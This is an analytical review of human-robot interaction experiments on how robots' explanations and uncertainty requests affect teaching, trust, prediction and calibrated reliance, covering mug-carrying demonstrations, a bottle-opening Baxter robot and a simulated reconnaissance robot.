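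### Three ways to ask for a demonstration

In the experiment with people, 12 participants guided a physical Franka arm by hand while it held a mug. They had moderate experience with robots, averaging 4.2 on a seven-point scale. The researchers told them four goals at the start and repeated the goals before each condition: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, stay away from electronics and stay away from people.

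Every participant received all three kinds of request, in a balanced order:

- **No guidance:** a plain request to show how to move the mug to the edge of the table.
- **Watching:** the arm first carried out the movement that its current reward function favoured, then the participant received a similar request.
- **Explanation:** the message said that the robot was uncertain about a particular feature and asked the participant to focus on it.

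With each kind of request, participants gave three demonstrations to correct how the robot handled distance from a person and three to correct how it handled distance from the laptop, for a total of 216. The robot combined these with a fixed set of earlier demonstrations. The explanation always named the right feature, so the experiment measured the value of a correct diagnosis.

| Result | No guidance | Watching | Explanation |
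|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward score | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Seconds per demonstration | 17.3 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| Participants who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Only the explanation led to an improvement on average, and its advantage over both alternatives was statistically significant. The gain was small, about 2% of the range between the worst and best test movements. The differences in workload, time and preference were not significant.

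Participants who preferred to watch the robot liked having a concrete movement to correct. One described the correction as a small change to an existing path. Others valued being told exactly where to focus. One of the two who preferred no guidance said that knowing what the robot was unsure about made them think harder about how to convey the correction.

However, participants often misidentified the feature the robot had failed to learn when they watched it move, while those who heard the explanation overwhelmingly reported concentrating on the right one. A single movement can look wrong in several ways, just as videos of a robot's behaviour can fit several sets of weights. Yet as many people preferred watching as preferred the explanation, so a designer who relied on their preferences would have no reason to choose the explanation, even though it taught the robot more.

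Merker and colleagues didn't measure trust. A robot that admits to being unsure might seem honest or incompetent, and this experiment can't show which.

### Explanation, attention or weighting

The three conditions in the table differ in more than the robot's message. The robot also weighted old and new demonstrations differently, but only in the explanation condition. Merker and colleagues limited the weighting to that condition because a robot that hasn't directed someone's attention has no information about where that attention went. But this means the main result could come from the message, the weighting or both.

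When they reran the learning without the special weighting, the demonstrations given after an explanation changed the score by −0.017, almost exactly the same as in the other two conditions. When they applied the weighting in all three conditions, the explanation still did better than the other two, but the differences were no longer significant. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit of the message.

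The weighting therefore accounts for most of the measured gain. It may have worked without an explanation because participants knew all four goals and had just heard them again. They kept the mug about as far from the laptop on average without the explanation as they did after it (0.378 versus 0.380 on the study's scale). Their new demonstrations already contained much of the missing information, and the robot only had to stop relying on the old ones for that feature.

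The message changed how people behaved. When it named distance from a person, the distance that participants kept from the laptop varied over three times as much between them as it did without guidance. This is consistent with people controlling the features that the message didn't mention less carefully. A robot that doesn't adjust for this can wrongly infer that people don't care about those features, and lose some of what it had already learned.

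People also disagreed about what the message meant. Some took uncertainty about "distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved closer than they otherwise did. Others moved as far away as they could, so participants varied more on the named feature as well. The message identifies the feature but not what the robot currently believes about it. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a visualisation of the intended behaviour, which might also suit the people who preferred to watch.

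All this suggests that the message worked more as an instruction than as an explanation. Participants could follow it without understanding the robot's reward function. The message both stated the robot's uncertainty and asked participants to focus on the feature, and no group received only one of these. Experimenters could compare "focus on the laptop" with "I am uncertain about the laptop", using the same weighting in both conditions. If people teach equally well either way, stating the uncertainty adds nothing to the robot's learning, although it might still affect trust.

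Merker and colleagues' later coffee-mug study, *Asking Smarter Questions*, comes closer to separating these influences. Naming the feature helped about as much as correcting the robot's starting belief about it. But they again changed the learning rule along with the message.

The later study also suggests why the explanation didn't reduce workload in the first one. When people only had to choose between movements, the message lowered their workload from about 25 to 17 points. Such a message narrows what people have to think about, but it can't do much to reduce the physical effort of guiding an arm by hand. Participants in the first study rated the physical demand of guiding at 31.7, compared with 3.8 for answering questions.

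### Whether a request can create a preference

Ambiguity-sensitive querying is meant to distinguish people who don't care about a feature from those who neglected it. The experiment couldn't test this, because every participant had been told to care about all four features.

An owner who considers the laptop junk would be a harder case. They let the cup pass the laptop at any distance, and the robot asks them to focus on the laptop. They might reasonably assume the robot has a reason to ask, and so keep the cup well away from the laptop. The learning rule then makes things worse by discounting the earlier demonstrations, which were the only sign of the owner's indifference, and relying on the new ones that the request produced.

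Research on food choices shows how strongly an instruction can affect the weights a model infers. Hutcherson, Tusche and Kable (2022), in *Evidence accumulation, not ‘self-control’, explains dorsolateral prefrontal activation during normative choice*, analysed three samples of people (114 in all) who accepted or rejected foods. In some rounds participants chose naturally, and in others they were instructed to focus on health or taste.

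| Estimated weight | Natural choice | Focus on health |
|---|---|---|
| Tastiness | 0.0058 | 0.0027 |
| Healthiness | 0.0005 | 0.0042 |

A robot that saw only the choices made under the health instruction would wrongly conclude that these people put health ahead of taste. When they chose naturally, taste counted about twelve times as much. The instruction was more forceful than a robot's remark about its uncertainty, and the study doesn't suggest that the instruction permanently changed what anyone wanted. But a robot that learns from prompted behaviour and acts on it when nobody is prompting would make the same mistake.

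Even rewording a question can affect the answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short stretches of a vehicle's journey. Someone can prefer the stretch that collected more points or the one with the better decisions, and learning algorithms differ in which they assume. Changing only the question moved people's answers towards the rule an algorithm assumes, though the effect was significant only for certain rules in certain settings.

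Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider this useful because an algorithm learns better from people who answer as it expects. The same argument supports Merker and colleagues' request, because it makes the robot's assumption about attention more accurate. The argument holds only if the person already has a preference that the request can bring out. If they have none, the robot will interpret their compliance as a preference.

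As a remedy, Merker and colleagues propose that the robot first ask whether the feature matters and request demonstrations only if it does. The owner with the junk laptop could then say no. Some people would probably still say yes because the question makes the laptop seem important. To test this, experimenters could secretly assign some participants a weight of zero on the laptop, vary the request, and measure how far the robot's learned weight rises above zero. People following an assigned weight might resist the suggestion better than people relying on their own vague preferences, so the experiment would probably underestimate the problem.

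### When the feature isn't on the robot's list

The robot can ask only about features it already measures. If the person is steering around a stack of papers and the robot has no feature for papers, it can't ask about them. It may ask about the laptop instead, because each time the papers move, the cup takes a different route and passes the laptop at a different distance. The language model can cause a similar problem by removing a feature that matters to this person but not to most people.

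Naming one gap can also suggest that there are no others. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, point out that people draw conclusions about a robot's knowledge from its questions. In their example, a robot knows where to stack dishes but not how high to carry them. Its most informative question may compare a low path that ends with the dishes stacked and a high path that doesn't, which makes it look as if the robot hasn't learned to stack. Robots that chose questions partly for what they would reveal to people learned just as quickly and gave people a better idea of what they had learned. But even a well-chosen question about the laptop can't show the owner that the robot doesn't know about the papers.

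One solution is for the robot to detect when nothing on its list of features explains what the person is doing. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a person keeps pushing a cup closer to the table, but the robot has no feature for the cup's height above the table. The robot estimates both the feature weights and how closely the person's actions follow any set of weights it can represent. If no set fits, the second estimate falls, and the robot draws only weak conclusions from the push. Merker and colleagues' attention numbers are a version of this second estimate with a separate value for each feature.

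This keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but it still doesn't learn what the person wanted. Bobu and colleagues also admit that a missing feature can look like ordinary human imprecision, especially if the robot has enough features to explain almost any correction. It may then need many corrections before it detects that a feature is missing.

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks for data about the missing feature itself. The person guides the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to the stack of papers, for example, they could start with the cup directly above the stack and move it away. In tests with a physical arm and a user study in simulation, this method needed less data than learning a whole reward function from raw demonstrations, and the learned reward generalized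 better to new situations.

People can add a feature more quickly by describing it in words. The system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) takes a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" and uses a language model to edit the robot's list of features. It can add the laptop, broaden it to all electronics and remove a wooden bowl that doesn't matter. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. In seven simulated cases with different errors in the list, the system scored between 0.91 and 1.00 out of 1, while a version that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. Twelve people who typed their own corrections rated the full system better at understanding their intent than two simpler systems.

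These people were assigned preferences that most people would find sensible, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and corrected the robot to match them. The system relies on the language model's common sense, and its designers report that it breaks down when a preference is personal or counterintuitive. It also doesn't account for how strongly the person feels. If they say "stay even further away from the laptop", it infers that the laptop matters but not that it should matter more. An owner with an unusual wish may therefore have to explain it to the robot, because the wish probably won't be on the robot's list or among the things the language model expects a typical person to want.

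## The medicine bottle experiment: action steps, forces or a text summary

The students in *A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) only watched a robot, whereas people in Merker and colleagues' experiments taught one after hearing its explanation. The students all saw the same videos of a robot trying to open a medicine bottle, but different groups saw different accounts of what the robot was doing.

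### Learning from a glove

A robot can't easily learn to open a safety cap by watching video, because the push or squeeze that releases the lock is almost invisible. Edmonds and colleagues therefore recorded people opening bottles while wearing a glove with 26 force sensors. Of the 64 demonstrations, 29 used an ordinary cap, 23 used a cap that has to be pushed and twisted, and 12 used one that has to be pinched and twisted.

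A two-armed robot called Baxter learned two models from these recordings. One is a grammar of actions. It treats each demonstration as a sentence whose words are actions such as grasp, push, twist and pull, and the probability of each action depends on the ones before it. The learning method looks for a grammar that makes the demonstrations probable but isn't too large. The grammar can produce sequences that nobody demonstrated, but it can't add new actions.

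The other model predicts the next action from forces. The robot can't directly copy the forces of a human hand, because its gripper has fewer fingers and different sensors. One neural network compresses the glove's readings into eight numbers, and a second translates the gripper's readings into the same eight-number format, as if they came from a human hand in an equivalent position. A third uses these numbers to predict what a person would do next. This model responds to the gripper's force readings, but it takes into account only the current action, not the whole sequence.

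A program called a generalized Earley parser combines the two by searching for the sequence of actions that is most probable under both. Suppose the robot has just grasped the cap. In a simplified version of the paper's example, the grammar gives pushing a probability of 0.6 and pinching 0.4, while the force model gives pushing 0.1 and pinching 0.6. The combined scores are:

- push: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06
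- pinch: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

The robot pinches, although the grammar alone favoured a push.

Edmonds and colleagues had the robot try to open five bottles, two of them new, 31 times each. It succeeded significantly more often with the two models combined than with the grammar alone (χ² = 10.1, p = 0.0015) or the force model alone (χ² = 13.0, p < 0.001). The two single models did about equally well overall (χ² = 0.13, p = 0.72), though the grammar did slightly better on the ordinary cap and the force model did better on the pinch-and-twist cap, the hardest of the five. The force model did much worse on the new bottles, while the grammar did about as well on them as on similar familiar ones.

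### What "mechanistic" and "functional" mean here

Each model supplied a display. The steps display showed the sequence of actions the robot was planning and carrying out. The forces display showed the gripper with its palm coloured from green (no force) to red (the strongest force in the human demonstrations).

Edmonds and colleagues call the steps a mechanistic explanation because the steps describe the process of opening the bottle. They call the forces a functional explanation because the forces show the effects of the robot's last action, which help determine the next one.

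The second label departs from its usual meaning in psychology. *Explanation and inference* (Lombrozo and Gwynne, 2014) defines functional explanations as those that appeal to functions or goals. One of its examples is an invented plant with a speckled pattern. A mechanistic explanation of the pattern is that a gene causes it, and a functional explanation is that it attracts butterflies for pollination. By this standard, "I am pushing to release the lock" would be functional, but a red palm isn't, because it doesn't show what the push is for.

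The experiment compares two kinds of "how" explanation, although the labels may suggest a comparison of "how" with "why". In the terms used for the household robot, the action display is a list of steps and the forces display is a sensor reading. Neither gives a reason, because neither includes a goal or a priority. The forces display isn't an outcome explanation either, because it shows the force the gripper is applying and not the result the robot expects, such as a loose cap.

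### One success, one failure and five kinds of explanation

Edmonds and colleagues randomly assigned 163 psychology students to five groups. They excluded 13 who failed a test of whether they understood the forces display, which left 30 in each group. Every student watched one successful and one failed attempt to open the same bottle, in an order that varied between students. The steps and forces displays ran alongside the video, in time with the robot's movements.

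The text group saw a summary at the end of each video of why the robot had succeeded or failed. The researchers wrote these summaries based on the robot's action plan. In an example from *Learning How and Why* (Edmonds, 2021), a dissertation by one of the researchers, the robot reports that it succeeded "because I pushed on the cap three times and twisted the cap twice".

The students then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted or believed that the robot could open a medicine bottle. Next, they watched a new, successful attempt that paused after each action, and predicted the next action from eight options. They saw no explanations during this part, so it tested what they had learned from the earlier videos. The group averages, with standard deviations in brackets, come from *Supplementary Materials for A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019).

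| Explanation | Trust (0 to 100) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 (16.8) | 48% (18) |
| Live steps | 81.9 (17.4) | 64% (23) |
| Live forces | 75.7 (16.2) | 54% (23) |
| Live steps and forces | 82.6 (17.5) | 64% (20) |
| Text summary afterwards | 70.1 (22.7) | 59% (22) |

Trust differed among the five groups (F(4, 145) = 2.85, p = 0.026). It was higher with action steps than with no explanation (t(58) = 2.27, p = 0.027) or a text summary (t(58) = 2.22, p = 0.030). It was also higher with steps and forces together than with no explanation (t(58) = 2.42, p = 0.019) or a text summary (t(58) = 2.35, p = 0.022). Forces alone did not significantly raise trust.

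Prediction accuracy also differed between groups (F(4, 145) = 3.12, p = 0.017). All groups did much better than the 12.5% expected from guessing. Compared with no explanation, people predicted the robot more accurately after seeing steps with forces (t(58) = 3.29, p = 0.002), steps alone (t(58) = 2.99, p = 0.004) or text (t(58) = 2.14, p = 0.036), although text did not make them trust it more.

### Which differences hold up

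Five groups allow ten pairwise comparisons for each measure. Edmonds and colleagues tested each comparison at the usual threshold of 0.05 and mention no correction for multiple comparisons. The simplest strict correction would divide the threshold by ten, to 0.005. None of the four trust differences would then be significant. The two gains in prediction from action steps would still be significant, but the gain from text would not.

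A better analysis supports the main finding about steps. Without the text group, the other four groups form a crossed design like the apartment study's, with steps present or absent and forces present or absent, so each display needs only one test. In calculations from the published averages, steps raised trust by 8.6 points (p ≈ 0.008) and accuracy by 13 percentage points (p ≈ 0.001). Forces raised trust by 2.4 points and accuracy by 3 percentage points, but neither gain differs reliably from zero.

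Showing forces may still increase trust. The 95% confidence interval for forces alone against no explanation runs from about −5 to +13 points of trust, so the true effect could be as large as the one measured for steps. Trust also did not differ significantly between the steps group and the forces group. The experiment provides reasonable evidence that steps help, but it can't establish that they help more than forces.

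The 13 exclusions could also make the forces display look more helpful than it is for a typical viewer. Only two groups saw the display, and if the excluded students came mostly from those groups, the students who remained were better than average at reading it. This wouldn't explain the result for steps alone, because that group never saw the forces.

### Why the text summary may have failed

Grossman reports in *What would make you trust a robot?* that the poor result for text surprised the researchers, since the summary covered the critical part of the task. They conclude that an explanation has to be closely tied in time to the robot's behaviour. But besides its timing, the summary differed from the steps display in using sentences instead of a diagram. It also counted only the pushes and twists, while the sequence in the paper's illustration has 14 actions. And it put the robot's failure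 into words, which may have made the failure more prominent.

The forces display was also live and visual, but it did not reliably raise trust. It lacked a description of the task in terms people would use themselves. The result therefore does not show that live visual feedback in general builds trust, though later researchers sometimes treat it that way. *Immersive Explainability* (2025), which projects a robot's navigation decisions into virtual reality, cites it as evidence that comprehensive real-time visual feedback fosters trust better than summary text.

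Timing seems to matter in other settings. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) tested an automated car that explained its actions either before or after carrying them out, and people tended to trust it most when the explanation came first. But average trust across the early and late explanations was not significantly higher than trust with no explanation (p = 0.48). A late explanation may therefore do little for trust even if an early one helps. The bottle robot gave its summary even later, after the whole attempt.

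The evidence on medium is mixed. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) compared visual, rule-based and verbal explanations of an optimisation task among 213 people. Trust was higher with explanations than without, and the three formats did not differ significantly (p = 0.26). But in *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), people who shared control with a robot reported better understanding and more trust when feedback about its plan was visual rather than auditory. That study compared sight with sound, so it doesn't show that a diagram works better than written words.

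Text can work very well if people see it in time. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot and asked what it would do next. People were right about 14% of the time without any signal and 88% of the time when a text display on the robot announced the action, for example "TURNING LEFT". This test was easier than the bottle experiment because the text gave the answer just before the question. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the summary in the bottle experiment did poorly because it was written.

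More live information isn't always better. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote comments of up to eight words for a robot guide dog to speak as it walked. Two of the 12 participants were blind or visually impaired, and the others wore eye masks. Comments every three seconds that combined obstacles with the planned route generally received the best ratings. A version that commented every two seconds, based on a longer record of what the camera had seen, did worse. The difference in trust was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and with so few participants this is only a hint. The result is consistent with the bottle experiment, where adding forces to steps raised trust by less than one point.

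Experimenters could separate timing from medium by presenting the same 14 steps as either a diagram or text, and either live or afterwards. If live text did as well as the live diagram, timing would be the more likely explanation. They would then need a separate test to compare a short summary with the full list.

### Predicting a robot isn't the same as trusting it

Edmonds and colleagues use prediction accuracy as a second measure of trust, assuming that people trust a robot more when they can predict what it will do. But predictability doesn't always justify trust, since a robot that drops every bottle is also predictable. In their experiment, the text group predicted better than the group without explanations but trusted the robot slightly less. Cohen and colleagues found that text made participants' predictions about six times as accurate, but differences in trust were not significant.

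Prediction accuracy is a better measure of understanding, but a narrow one. The steps display taught people the names of the robot's actions, while students who had seen only the video had to work out which movement counted as "ungrasp" or "move". The sequence also repeats a cycle of grasping, pushing, twisting, letting go and moving back, so someone could score well by memorising it. Students didn't have to explain why the cap needed a push or predict what the robot would do with a different lock.

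The trust question was narrow too, because it asked only about the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. In Smithsonian magazine's *A New Study Finds People Prefer Robots That Explain Themselves*, two of the researchers write that the next challenge is to get people from trusting a robot with one task to trusting it in general. The narrow question may be one reason explanations raised trust here but not in the scout game. The article's title also overstates the findings, because the experiment did not ask people which explanation they preferred.

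The experiment also can't show whether the extra trust was calibrated. Every group saw the same robot succeed once and fail once, so the ten points of trust that action steps added can't reflect a difference in ability. They don't prove that people trusted the robot too much either, because one success is enough to show that a robot is able to open a bottle, even if it often fails. To test calibration, experimenters would have to show people a reliable robot and an unreliable one with the same kind of display, and see whether the display helped people tell them apart.

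### What persuades people and what opens the bottle

Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the parts of a robot that increase trust the most need not be those that contribute most to its performance. The force model was especially useful for the hardest cap, but the action steps, not the forces, raised trust.

This split is possible because the robot has a network trained to turn a pattern of forces into its next action, while a spectator who sees a palm turn red has no way of knowing how much force this cap needs. The steps use words people already use for the task, and viewers can check each one against the movement in the video. Edmonds and colleagues suggest that the live steps also make the robot seem to be making rational decisions, while the forces may be too tedious to give that impression.

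The split is smaller than it sounds, because across all five bottles the grammar alone opened about as many as the force model alone. The steps were therefore useful as well as persuasive. The example sequence in the paper's description of the displays consists of pushes and twists, which suggests that the students didn't see the pinch-and-twist cap, where forces helped the robot most. People might find the forces more convincing if the lock made their importance obvious.

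The researchers recommend building robots from components that earn trust as well as components that perform well. But a designer could choose a display because it raises ratings, even though it leaves out the cause of the robot's failures. Suppose the robot makes two attempts with the same steps (grasp, push, twist, pull), and the second fails because the push is too weak. The steps display would look the same both times until the cap failed to come off, while the forces display would show a less red palm during the second push.

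Someone who had to correct the robot would need that information, but the students couldn't correct it. The robot learned nothing from them and its goal was fixed, so the experiment provides no evidence about value alignment. A follow-up could show people a failed attempt and let them change an action or adjust the force. People who had seen only the steps might trust the robot more and still be worse at correcting it.

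## The reconnaissance experiment: confidence levels or sensor readings

The students who watched the medicine bottle robot never had to act on its explanations. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) gave people a robot whose advice could get them killed in a simulation.

In their browser game, a person and a simulated robot search a foreign town together. The robot goes into each building first, with a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, a camera that can spot gunmen and a microphone that picks up conversations. It then declares the building safe or dangerous, and the person decides whether to wear protective gear. Putting the gear on and taking it off each take about 30 seconds. If the person meets a threat without it, they die and the team has to search the whole town again.

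### Explanations from the parts of a planner

The robot never knows for certain what a building contains, so it plans with a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model for choosing actions when sensors are unreliable. The model specifies the possible states of the world, the robot's actions and their likely effects, the possible sensor readings and their reliability, and a reward for each state. The robot gains reward for finished searches and a healthy teammate, and loses reward as time passes.

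Suppose the robot starts with a 30% probability that a café holds gunmen. It believes that its camera spots gunmen 95% of the time and never raises a false alarm. It also believes that the microphone picks up suspicious talk in 80% of buildings with gunmen and 10% of buildings without. The camera now shows nobody, but the microphone picks up suspicious talk. The probability of gunmen is

(0.3 × 0.05 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.15

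If the robot counts a death as five lost minutes, the expected loss from going in without gear is 0.73 minutes. Using the gear adds a full minute, so the robot declares the café safe.

An explanation can come from any part of this calculation. The designers write the sentences in advance, and the robot picks one and fills in any numbers.

| Part of the planner | Explanation for the café |
|---|---|
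| Belief | "I am 85% confident that the café is safe." |
| Predicted outcome | "There is a 15% chance that you will die without protective gear." |
| Observation | "My camera shows no gunmen, but my microphone picked up suspicious talk." |
| Sensor reliability | "My camera misses gunmen 5% of the time." |
| Reward | "Going in without gear is a little risky, but the gear would slow you down." |

For the explanation in the last row, the robot calculates the expected reward separately for keeping its teammate alive and for finishing quickly, then chooses a favourable or unfavourable sentence for each. The result is an outcome explanation with a benefit and a drawback, but it omits how much each goal counts.

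The sentences come from the planner, so the same method works for other robots that plan this way. Wang and colleagues tested only two of the parts individually, belief and observation.

### Explanations helped with the faulty robot

Wang and colleagues recruited 160 people online and analysed data from 140 of them, with 18 to 31 in each of six groups. Each participant searched eight buildings in each of three missions, always with the same type of robot. The reliable robot was always right, while the faulty one had a broken camera that missed gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. Depending on the group, the robot gave no explanation, a confidence level or the readings of its three sensors.

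After each mission, people rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the robot's ability and how well they felt they understood its decisions, which the researchers call transparency. The game recorded the other measures.

| | Faulty: none | Faulty: confidence | Faulty: sensors | Reliable: none | Reliable: confidence | Reliable: sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 | 6.39 | 6.18 | 6.57 |
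| Transparency (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 5.51 | 5.71 | 5.82 | 5.53 | 6.27 |
| Compliance | 74% | 85% | 82% | 93% | 88% | 93% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 92% | 87% | 93% | 88% | 93% |
| Missions completed | 52% | 97% | 94% | 77% | 95% | 92% |

Both explanations significantly improved every measure except compliance when the robot was faulty, but neither made a significant difference when it was reliable. The researchers suggest that people who worked with a robot that was always right had no reason to study its explanations.

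The two forms of explanation did not differ significantly on any measure for either robot. But with about 20 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around 0.9 standard deviations or more. People made somewhat better decisions with confidence levels than with sensor readings when the robot was faulty, and somewhat worse decisions when it was reliable. If the difference for the reliable robot is real, it may be because seeing a figure below 100% leads people to override the robot when it is right.

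### Why compliance hardly changed

Compliance with the faulty robot hides two changes that partly cancel out. About one in six of its recommendations was wrong. From that figure and the averages in the table, it is possible to estimate how often people followed right and wrong advice:

| Faulty robot | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 78% | 57% | 13% |
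| Confidence level | 96% | 28% | 6% |
| Sensor readings | 91% | 34% | 7% |

Always obeying the robot would have made people right about 83% of the time. Without an explanation, they did worse than that, because they rejected a lot of good advice and still accepted most of the bad. With either explanation, people followed more of the good advice and less of the bad, which is how people with calibrated trust should behave.

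Their ratings are harder to interpret. People who received explanations trusted the robot with the broken camera about as much as others trusted the perfect one. Wang and colleagues argue that the faulty robot earned this trust because the explanations made it more useful. The questionnaire may also have hidden some well-founded doubts. Only two of its 13 items on ability, listed in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023), are specifically about the camera. Someone who gave those two the lowest score and the rest the highest would average 6.08 out of 7.

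People may also credit the robot for their own success. Gurney and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent, even after accounting for the type of robot and how often they had followed it. Each additional correct choice, out of 24, was associated with a rating 0.13 points higher on the seven-point scale. The evidence for a similar link with ratings of the robot's ability was weaker. Still, an explanation could raise trust simply because people make more correct choices with it.

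### Two rounds of recruitment

A companion paper weakens the comparison between explanations and no explanation. *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) describes two rounds of data collection. In the first, some groups received no explanation and others received readings from only two sensors, the weapons sensor and the camera. After disappointing results, the researchers added confidence levels and three-sensor readings in a second round. The results for people without explanations are identical in both papers, so the main experiment evidently compares people from different rounds.

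| | No explanation (round 1) | Two sensors (round 1) | Three sensors (round 2) | Confidence (round 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, faulty robot | 72% | 74% | 87% | 92% |
| Correct decisions, reliable robot | 93% | 95% | 93% | 88% |
| Missions completed, faulty robot | 52% | 43% | 94% | 97% |
| Missions completed, reliable robot | 77% | 76% | 92% | 95% |

(The two figures for the reliable robot with two sensors are calculated from the published averages.)

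With the reliable robot, people in the second round completed far more missions than people in the first, although their decisions were no better. The explanations are an unlikely cause, because one of the two first-round groups also received them. Something else about the second round probably made missions easier to complete. Correct decisions are therefore better evidence than mission success that explanations helped people with the faulty robot.

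Dropouts may have made the explanations look better too. The companion paper excluded 18 people with incomplete data, all from groups that received explanations. The group sizes suggest that most were in the second round, which would have lost almost a fifth of its participants. If impatient people were more likely to quit, those who remained were probably more careful than average.

Wang and colleagues have a plausible explanation for why the three-sensor report helped people and the two-sensor report didn't. Someone who suspects that the camera is broken can't tell from "no gunmen detected" whether to wear the gear. The microphone provides a second check for gunmen, so the three-sensor report helps them decide. In the team's 2015 pilot, *Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations*, people who received the two-sensor report from the faulty robot felt that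 they understood it better (5.0 against 4.2), but they didn't complete significantly more missions or trust it more.

Unlike the other report, the two-sensor version also advised people to wear the gear in dangerous buildings and mentioned that it would slow them down. The researchers removed this text from the second round because it was redundant. A fair test of the microphone's value would put both reports in the same round, with the same wording apart from the extra reading.

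### How a confidence figure can hide a broken camera

A person can make good decisions with a confidence level and still have no idea what is wrong with the robot. Suppose the camera from the café case is completely broken, but the robot doesn't know it. The team searches three buildings:

| Building | Camera | Microphone | Robot's confidence that it is safe | What is inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
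| Bakery | No gunmen | Friendly talk | 99.5% | Nobody |
| Café | No gunmen | Suspicious talk | 85% | Gunmen |
| Hotel | No gunmen | Suspicious talk | 85% | Gunmen |

A teammate who hears the sensor readings can tell that the camera missed gunmen twice and the microphone was right each time. One who hears only the confidence levels can learn a rule that works just as well in these three buildings, such as wearing the gear whenever the figure is below 90%.

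The next building is a warehouse where a loud generator drowns out the microphone, so the robot relies on its camera and is 98% confident that the warehouse is safe. The person with the rule goes in unprotected. The person who knows that the camera is broken ignores its reading, goes back to the original 30% chance of gunmen, and wears the gear. Only this person would know which part to repair.

The 2016 experiment didn't ask people what was broken, but *Is It My Looks?* (Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, 2018) did. It tested 61 people from a US military school. Each person went on eight missions, with a differently configured robot each time, and searched 15 buildings per mission. Half of the robots gave confidence levels. The robots also differed in whether they looked like dogs and whether they admitted their mistakes, but neither difference had a significant effect over the whole experiment.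 Every robot was wrong about three of the 15 buildings.

| | No explanation | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Transparency (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Compliance | 89% | 79% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85% |
| Named the faulty component | 41% | 28% |

All five differences were significant. Since everyone used both kinds of robot, neither the recruitment rounds nor uneven dropouts can explain them. By the same calculation as before, people followed nearly all of the robot's wrong advice when it gave no explanation and about a third when it gave a confidence level. This is solid evidence that confidence levels help people decide when to override a robot.

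When the robot gave confidence levels, people felt they understood it better but were worse at naming the part that needed repair. Wang and colleagues suspect that people relied on the confidence level and stopped thinking about where the advice came from, while those without it had to work out the problem from experience. A designer who only asked people whether they understood the robot would have drawn the wrong conclusion about its transparency.

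The 2018 experiment didn't include sensor readings. It shows that confidence levels can hinder diagnosis, but the idea that sensor readings improve it is only inferred from what they contain. Experimenters could settle this by giving some people confidence levels and others sensor readings, asking both groups to name the broken part, and then breaking a different sensor to see who adapts.

Explanations lowered compliance in the 2018 study. In the 2016 study, compliance with the faulty robot was higher when it gave explanations, but not significantly. Decisions improved with explanations in both studies. Researchers who measured only compliance could therefore have concluded that explanations reduce trust, increase it or have no effect.

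### Trust follows good decisions more than obedience

Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, looked at how trust developed among the 105 people who had worked with the faulty robot. Those who trusted it more after one mission were more likely to follow its first recommendation in the next. Over a whole mission, however, trust was more closely related to how often people decided correctly than to how often they obeyed:

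| Correlation with trust | Mission 1 | Mission 2 | Mission 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Correct decisions | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.54 |

The people who trusted the robot most had ignored its mistaken advice and then followed its next recommendation, which was correct. Those who followed both recommendations did not trust it significantly more than those who ignored both. Wang and colleagues conclude that trust may depend more on knowing when the robot is right than on thinking it is right.

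The analysis pools people who received different explanations, or none, which leaves open the simpler possibility that a confidence level or a three-sensor report helped people spot the mistake and separately made the robot seem more capable. Comparing people within each explanation group would show whether spotting a mistake goes with higher trust when everyone has the same information.

The researchers hope that robots will eventually adapt their explanations to each teammate, which requires predicting who is likely to follow advice. In *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (2023), Gurney, Pynadath and Wang found that a questionnaire about people's general tendency to trust others didn't predict compliance in the data from the 2016 experiments. But people who had followed the robot's first recommendation complied about 9 percentage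 points more often afterwards.

### A robot that also explains what it learned

The faulty robots kept making the same kind of mistake. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams* (Pynadath, Gurney and Wang, 2022) reports a later experiment with a robot that learned from its errors over a single mission of 45 buildings. The robot turned its current decision rule into a tree of yes-or-no tests and based its explanations on its path through the tree. It gave one group no explanation. It told a second group which sensor reading lay behind each decision. It told a third group this too, and also said after each outcome whether it had changed its rule.

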